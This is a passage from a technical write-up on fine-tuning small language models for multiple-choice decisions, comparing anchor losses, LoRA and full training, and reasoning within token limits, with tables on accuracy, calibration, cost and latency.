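| Full | 0.1 | 58.4% | 0.121 | 62.2% | 6 | 13 / 2 |
| Full | 0.01 | 57.1% | 0.144 | 62.4% | 26 | 12 / 2 |
| Full | 0 | 59.3% | 0.141 | 61.6% | 176 | 20 / 2 |
| LoRA | 1 | 58.0% | 0.159 | 54.9% | 1 | 7 / 1 |
| LoRA | 0.1 | 58.9% | 0.150 | 60.2% | 1 | 11 / 2 |
| LoRA | 0.01 | 61.0% | 0.121 | 59.0% | 4 | 19 / 2 |
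| LoRA | 0 | 59.7% | 0.165 | 59.8% | 108 | 38 / 2 |

The problem barely shows in the JevBench scores, where the four 4B models differ by a single question with full training. But without anchors, the 4B model kept writing after its answer on 69 questions. On 44 it ran to the length limit, mostly with an explanation, and on the other 25 it added the name of the option. This happened on 35 of the 37 long questions. The 0.6B model ran to the limit on 176 questions.

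Answer mass did not collapse in model B. Even without anchors, the valid tokens kept at least 91% of the probability at the first position on every dataset used to monitor training. The written answers also named the same option as the readout. A program that reads only the number in brackets would therefore get the right result, though the model would generate extra tokens.

The chat results matter more to someone who also uses the model as an assistant. The 4B model's replies did not become endless more often under any setting. The 0.6B model gave more endless replies as the anchors got weaker, often numbered lists. Anchors reduced the problem but may not have eliminated it. At full strength, seven replies became endless and one stopped being endless, a difference that could be due to chance.

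Standard tests of general ability also did not detect the change. Across four tests covering arithmetic, instruction following, trivia and word prediction, the fully trained 0.6B model without anchors averaged 36.6%, one percentage point higher than before training. These tests score only the probability of a given text, the final answer extracted from the output, or compliance with the stated instructions, so a model can do well on them even if it fails to stop at the right point.

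Part of the difference between the 4B and 0.6B models may come from how far fine-tuning moved each one from its original version. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its original version, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. At the start of the reply, the fully trained 4B model without anchors had a divergence of 0.048, less than the 0.062 of the 0.6B model with full anchors. Without anchors, the 0.6B model reached 3.19. But divergence isn't a reliable guide across models. LoRA without anchors gave the 4B model a divergence of 0.222 at the same point without making more of its chat replies endless.

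### Which anchors do the work

Li and Wagle also removed parts of the anchors, using full training and λ = 1. None of these removals measurably affected JevBench accuracy.

| Anchors used | 4B: answers that continue | 0.6B: answers that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 |
| None on the rest of the tree, outside the right option's path | 0 | 1 |
| None at the start and end of the answer | 3 | 3 |
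| Answer mass only | 16 | 39 |
| None | 69 | 176 |

Keeping the answer mass steady is not enough to limit changes in the rest of the model. The anchor on the start and end of the answer is barely needed, even though it is the only one that directly covers the point where the model should stop. The anchor on invalid tokens seems to protect that point too, presumably because the model uses the same weights for both.

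Training would take less compute without the nodes outside the right option's path, and dropping them caused no extra runaway answers. But 12 of the 0.6B model's chat replies then became endless, compared with 7 when all the anchors were kept. A developer with a 4B model could instead keep every anchor and lower λ to 0.01, which prevented nearly all the runaway answers. That setting would not make training faster, and it was not enough for the 0.6B model with full training.

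### Does LoRA make anchors unnecessary?

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, but in Li and Wagle's tests this only partly protected the rest of the model. Without anchors, LoRA cut the 4B model's runaway answers from 69 to 9, but the 0.6B model still had 108. In chat, the unanchored 0.6B model gave 38 newly endless replies with LoRA, compared with 20 with full training.

Other studies differ on how much LoRA helps. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older model that classifies text but does not write it, on several tasks in turn. Its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full training and 0.6 points with LoRA. But the LoRA version also had lower final accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%), so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

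*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) supports that explanation. It compared full training and LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B after each had learned about the same amount. On MMLU, both methods gained 168 correct answers, but full training lost 188 and LoRA lost 176. On a set of medical questions, LoRA lost more than full training (286 against 264).

LoRA with full anchors gave Li and Wagle their best 4B result without reasoning, at 84.0% with an ECE of 0.050. It got 13 questions right that the untrained model had missed, and missed 7 that the untrained model had got right. If the two models were equally good, each of these 20 questions would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is:

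```
p = 2 × P(13 or more heads in 20 tosses)
  = 2 × 137,980 / 1,048,576
  = 0.26
```

Equally good models would therefore produce such a result about one time in four. A probability below one in twenty would have required a split of 15 to 5. The improvement in ECE, from 0.057 to 0.050, could also easily be due to chance on 231 questions.

The evidence that LoRA beats full training is somewhat stronger. With full anchors, LoRA did better on ten questions and worse on one. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.01. But Li and Wagle made several such comparisons, and at λ = 0.01 LoRA did better on six questions and worse on seven. They also used a learning rate 50 times higher for LoRA, so the test can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of the learning rate.

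The sign test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not in training, and Li and Wagle trained each version only once. In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training a 2B decision model twice at PayPal, with the same random seed and nearly the same code. The runs differed mainly in the numerical precision of the letter scores, yet the two versions scored 61.3% and 67.6% on the 111 hard public JevBench questions, a gap of seven questions. LoRA's lead over full training is nine questions on the whole benchmark, so repeating both runs could shrink it a lot. As the anchors weaken, the LoRA scores fall from 84.0% to 79.2% and then rise to 82.3%, which also looks more like noise than an effect of the anchors.

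### Why option 10 loses votes to option 1

Fine-tuning moved some of the 4B model's answers from option 10 to option 1, and anchors appear to strengthen this effect. Both labels begin with the token "1" in Qwen's tokenizer, so the model then has to choose between a closing bracket and a zero. The table shows how often each model chose option 10 on the 658 MMLU-Pro questions with ten options:

| Model, full training | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
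|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45 | 31 | 32 | 25 | 24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

If the right answers were evenly spread, each option would be right about 66 times, so the untrained models already chose option 10 too rarely. Training made them choose it even less often, and stronger anchors generally reduced the number further.

Li and Wagle leave the cause open. It may lie in the training questions, three quarters of which have at most five options. On those questions, the closing bracket is the only valid token after "1", and the untrained model probably gives it nearly all the probability. The anchors then train the model to keep doing so, and this may carry over to longer lists. That would explain why stronger anchors have a larger effect, but nobody has tested it.

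Repeating the experiment with a tokenizer that keeps "10" as one token would show whether the shared digit is responsible. Until then, developers can avoid the shared digit by labeling lists of up to 26 options with letters. For longer lists, they can put the options in random order and check how often the tuned model chooses options 1 and 10.

### Who needs anchors

A model that only makes decisions doesn't need anchors. Geuter and colleagues trained their Jeff models without anchors or any other additional loss, because the software reads the decision at the end of the prompt and the tuned model never generates text. In three of the four models, they also let every prompt token attend to the tokens after it as well as those before it (*bidirectional attention*). This isn't possible when generating text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

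A developer who needs both decisions and text can often keep drift from affecting the text by keeping the LoRA matrices separate instead of merging them into the weights. The software switches the matrices on for a decision and off for everything else, so the original model writes all the text. Geuter and colleagues do this when they want written reasoning before a decision. Keeping the matrices separate also saves the extra training time that anchors take. The only drawback is that the serving software becomes somewhat more complex.

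Anchors are useful when the same tuned weights must also generate text, for instance because the developer has trained all the weights or needs to ship one merged model. If the model has to write a particular kind of text, another method may work better. Yoon and colleagues train the model to classify and to write an explanation at the same time, adding the two losses. They use a language model to write the example explanations and keep only those that lead to the right label.

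Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, found that decision training could badly impair a model's ability to write out its reasoning and to stop generating text. They repaired this with further training on written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. Their smaller models had seen about 2.7 million training examples, compared with 12,000 in Li and Wagle's anchor tests. Li and Wagle found that training without the anchor did not harm the 4B model's chat, but this may not hold for longer training. Their two models also both come from the Qwen family, and neither is large.

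The side effects of fine-tuning also depend on the kind of training text. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on only the option letters, to match how people answer opinion polls. Its replies to eight ordinary prompts did not noticeably change, but its accuracy on MMLU fell in most of the topics shown. Jo trained another copy on very short answers, each followed by a marker that ends the reply. That copy cut off about a third of its stories and told jokes without the punchline. This is the opposite of the runaway text in Li and Wagle's tests.

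A developer can check for both faults without labeled data by giving the original and tuned models a few hundred ordinary requests with the same length limit, then comparing how many replies reach the limit and how many have become much shorter. In Li and Wagle's tests, the fully anchored 4B model gave shorter replies than the original on 103 of 150 requests that called for a brief answer, and longer ones on 35. Anchors on decision prompts did not prevent the shortening, though it may be welcome in a support tool.

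## Does reasoning before the answer make training unnecessary?

For hard questions that take several steps, reasoning can replace training and often works better. The untrained model writes out its reasoning first, and the software then reads the option probabilities as before. This doesn't change the weights, so it has none of the side effects of fine-tuning. But each decision takes seconds instead of a fraction of a second and costs several times as much. Reasoning also helps little with routine sorting, or with labels that follow a company's own conventions.

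### Reasoning within a token limit

Li and Wagle tested this on Qwen3.5-4B. They turned on the model's thinking mode and stated a token limit in the prompt. If the model was still reasoning at the limit, the software stopped it. The software then closed the reasoning, added the usual opening `Best answer: [` and scored the numbered options.

The table shows the results on the 231 public JevBench questions. "Won" is the number of questions the model got right only with reasoning, and "lost" is the number it got right only without it.

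| Token limit | Accuracy | Hard questions | Won / lost | ECE | Brier score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 81.4% | 64.9% | – | 0.057 | 0.247 | 0 |
| 256 | 80.5% | 60.4% | 9 / 11 | 0.075 | 0.247 | 255 |
| 512 | 84.8% | 68.5% | 17 / 9 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 462 |
| 1,024 | 89.2% | 78.4% | 24 / 6 | 0.042 | 0.158 | 711 |
| 2,048 | 91.8% | 83.8% | 28 / 4 | 0.066 | 0.136 | 1,115 |
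| 4,096 | 94.8% | 90.1% | 35 / 4 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 1,822 |

Reasoning did not help when it was limited to 256 tokens or fewer. The model begins by restating the task, and it finished reasoning within 256 tokens on only nine questions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it got 31 more questions right than without reasoning, and 28 of those were hard. Eleven of its 12 remaining mistakes came from reasoning that the software cut off, so a higher limit might help further.

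Training has not raised the same model's accuracy as much as reasoning has. Plumb-4B, the best fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B on Li and Wagle's list, scores 89.6% on these questions without reasoning. The fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B scores 93.1%, about the same as the untrained 4B model with reasoning. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, ran a similar test of the untrained 4B model with lettered options and also got 93.1%.

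### Which decisions improve

Ding and colleagues also tested four untrained Qwen models on 8,359 other decisions, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Kind of decision | Questions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as sorting requests | 2,626 | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Public reasoning tests | 2,487 | 58.9% | 78.4% |
| Multi-step, such as comparing dates | 3,246 | 52.3% | 87.5% |

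Reasoning raised accuracy on date comparisons from 35.5% to 99.0%. On the routine decisions, it corrected 183 wrong answers but changed 99 right answers to wrong ones.

Models that decide in one step struggle with multi-step questions, even when trained to make decisions. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 738 questions by how many tokens of reasoning Qwen3.8-27B needed to answer them. Jev correctly answered 99% of the questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens, but only 50% of those that took more than 4,000.

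A second experiment helps explain why. Yang and colleagues wrote logs in which a user joins and leaves projects, mixed with entries about other users. Jev was always correct about what happened on a given day, but after 16 changes it identified the user's current projects correctly only 64% of the time. Reasoning first raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on this task from 77% to 100%.

Starting from a model that could already reason barely improved accuracy after training. The team trained the decision model Kev-4B from a base model and from a version that had learned to reason, and the two scored 87.2% and 87.4%, respectively, on the graded questions. Reasoning ability seems to help only when the model writes its reasoning out.

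### Confidence after reasoning

In Li and Wagle's test, the Brier score fell by two thirds, mostly because more answers were right. The changes in ECE are too small to interpret on 231 questions.

In the larger test by Ding and colleagues, raw probabilities became more overconfident as the reasoning got longer. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best-fitting temperature rose from 1.61 with no reasoning to 4.07 with full reasoning. At those temperatures, a raw probability of 0.9999 on a yes/no question scales to about 0.997 without reasoning but only 0.91 with full reasoning. With a separate temperature for each length, ECE stayed at or below 0.036. A developer who changes the token limit should refit the temperature.

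Other studies disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident on questions about climate and health. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning improved calibration, though forcing a model to reason for longer did not reliably improve it further.

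For models that read images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made the probability of the top answer less well calibrated. Reasoning made agreement among several sampled answers a better measure of confidence, but sampling several answers multiplies the compute required.

### What it costs

Li and Wagle estimated the cost of a million JevBench decisions:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per million decisions |
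|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 86.6% | 653 | – | $27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain readout | 81.4% | 653 | 0 | $30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, limit of 1,024 | 89.2% | 673 | 711 | $194 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, limit of 4,096 | 94.8% | 673 | 1,822 | $450 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 94.4% | 584 | 7 | $2,477 |

The figures for Jev and GPT-5.6 Sol use their makers' prices. For Qwen3.5-4B, Li and Wagle scaled the price of a larger model by the amount of computation. The provider Fireworks charges $0.20 per million tokens for models with up to 16 billion weights, which need about 32 billion operations per token. Qwen3.5-4B needs 7.36 billion, so its price would be:

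```
price of reading = $0.20 × 7.36 / 32 = $0.046 per million tokens
price of writing = 5 × $0.046        = $0.23 per million tokens
cost per million decisions
  = 673 × $0.046 + 1,822 × $0.23     = $450
```

Writing costs more because the model must produce tokens one at a time. The factor of five is TypeSafe's figure for existing language models.

The real price may be quite different from this estimate. Fireworks charges more per unit of computation for small models, and at its list prices the plain readout would cost $65 or $131. But Together AI sells a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B for $0.04 per million input tokens, which is close to the estimate. OpenAI had promised the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol only until 21 November.

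### How long it takes

Reasoning increases decision time far more than cost. In Li and Wagle's test, the median time rose from 0.2 seconds without reasoning to 19.6 seconds with reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The run with a limit of 4,096 tokens took 27.5 seconds on a different graphics card. Ding and colleagues measured about 0.15 seconds without reasoning and 30.3 seconds with it, again for Qwen3.5-4B.

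Neither team had optimized its software for speed. Geuter and colleagues used a faster engine to generate reasoning with the same model at 4 milliseconds per token. At that speed, the 1,038 tokens that Ding and colleagues' model typically wrote would take about four seconds. That is still about 20 times Jev's median response time of 0.19 seconds, including network delay. The fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B took 0.044 seconds on the team's own hardware.

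### Reasoning only when unsure

Most decisions don't need reasoning, so software can make a quick decision first and let the model reason only if its confidence is low. Geuter and colleagues added this option to their trained Jeff models:

1. The trained model gives its usual probabilities. If the highest one is above a threshold for that type of question, the software accepts the answer.
2. Otherwise, the original model, without the LoRA matrices, writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning.
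3. The trained model reads the question and the reasoning and gives new probabilities.
4. The software averages the logarithms of the old and new probabilities, rescales the result to add up to one, and applies a temperature fitted for this step.

Suppose the first pass gives billing 0.55 and account 0.45, and the second gives billing 0.10 and account 0.90. Before the temperature, the average is:

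```
billing: sqrt(0.55 × 0.10) = 0.235   →  0.27
account: sqrt(0.45 × 0.90) = 0.636   →  0.73
```

The decision changes to account, but with less confidence than the second pass alone would give.

For the trained Gemma 4 31B, this raised Capability on OpenDecisions from 89.0 to 92.5 when the model reasoned on 16.5% of the questions, and to 94.1 when it reasoned on half of them. Reasoning and training therefore work well together.

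The model wrote only about 250 tokens per question that needed reasoning, although Li and Wagle saw no gain at that length. The lack of gain at 256 tokens may therefore come from how Qwen3.5 starts its reasoning, and other models or prompts may show gains with fewer tokens.

Some decisions can take much longer than the average. In a version of this setup with slightly less reasoning, the median decision took 0.05 seconds and the average 0.74, but one in ten took more than 2.5 seconds. A system that must always respond within a second could not use this version.

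Untrained models can also reason selectively. In Ding and colleagues' test on JevBench, Qwen3.5-4B answered 91.3% of the questions correctly when it reasoned on 33% of them, and 93.1% when it reasoned on all of them. Token use falls less than the number of questions reasoned on, because the selected questions need longer reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned on 29% of the questions but wrote 57% of the tokens it would have written by reasoning on all of them.

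### When confidence is a poor guide

Selective reasoning works only if low confidence identifies the questions whose answers reasoning can correct. Across 8,359 decisions, Ding and colleagues aimed to stay within 1.5 points of full accuracy while reasoning on at most half of the questions. All four models met the accuracy target, but they had to reason on 61% to 75% of the questions.

One reason training may still be needed is that a model can fail to work out the answer even when it reasons. Qwen3.5-27B had low confidence on nearly all the chess puzzles, so it reasoned on 98% of them. Its low confidence was justified, but full reasoning raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%.

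Sometimes the text of a ticket doesn't settle which team should get it, so even a perfectly calibrated model has low confidence. A fixed confidence threshold would send every such ticket for reasoning, which takes time and may make the model wrongly certain. Geuter and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold handles these ambiguous questions poorly.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Yang and colleagues gave Jev logs with a summary that left out the latest change. Jev often repeated the outdated summary, and its confidence barely helped identify these errors, so a confidence threshold would let many of them through. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence only 53% of the time, compared with 83% without a summary.

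Asking the model whether it can decide at a glance may be a better guide to when to reason than its confidence, as it was for three of the four models in Ding and colleagues' test. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates how likely its answer is to be right.

### Other ways to spend the computation

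A developer can also send uncertain questions to a larger model, which adds much less delay than long reasoning. Li and Chen tested this on 250 requests from CLINC150 with two sizes of the decision model kev. One run of the 0.8B model counts as one unit of computation, and one run of the 4B model as five.

| Method | Units per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model once | 1.00 | 64.4% |
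| Small model, averaged over two option orders | 2.00 | 65.2% |
| Best method of asking the small model again | 1.44 | 66.8% |
| Larger model for the least confident 5.6% | 1.28 | 68.4% |
| Larger model for the least confident 28% | 2.40 | 76.0% |

The difference between 66.8% and 68.4% is only four questions, but the gain from sending 28% of questions to the larger model is clear. On five other datasets, using the small model's confidence to choose which questions to send also beat choosing at random, by 2 to 7 points. With decider, another family of decision models, confidence did not always beat random choice, so Li and Chen recommend testing it for each model and dataset.

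They also found that shortening the list of options can help more than using a larger model. The 0.8B model scored 95.4% with five options, while the 4B model scored 80.0% with all 150. But the researchers built each short list from the right answer and options to which the model had given low probabilities. In practice, the right answer isn't known in advance. When the model selected 15 options itself, its accuracy was 62.2%, lower than its 69.0% with the full list.

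### Where training still has the advantage

Training is a better way than reasoning to teach a model specialized labels. In Ding and colleagues' test on a version of Banking77 with fewer categories, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy only from 79.2% to 81.1%. Fine-tuning the same model raised its accuracy on the full set of categories by 5 to 8 points.

Some of these labels follow conventions that nobody could deduce from the message. Yang and colleagues set aside 65 of 300 Banking77 questions because Qwen3.8-27B, even with reasoning, disagreed with the official label at least half the time. Some of those labels may be wrong. But if a company has good reasons for an unusual label, the model needs examples or a written rule.

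Training is also the better choice when there are many decisions to make. Li and Wagle estimate that reasoning with a limit of 4,096 tokens adds $420 per million decisions, or $4,200 a month for a company that makes ten million decisions a month. A fine-tuned model costs no more to run than the original and responds just as fast.

Training can also provide part of the benefit of reasoning without the delay, as it did for the Jeff models, whose teacher reasoned before answering.
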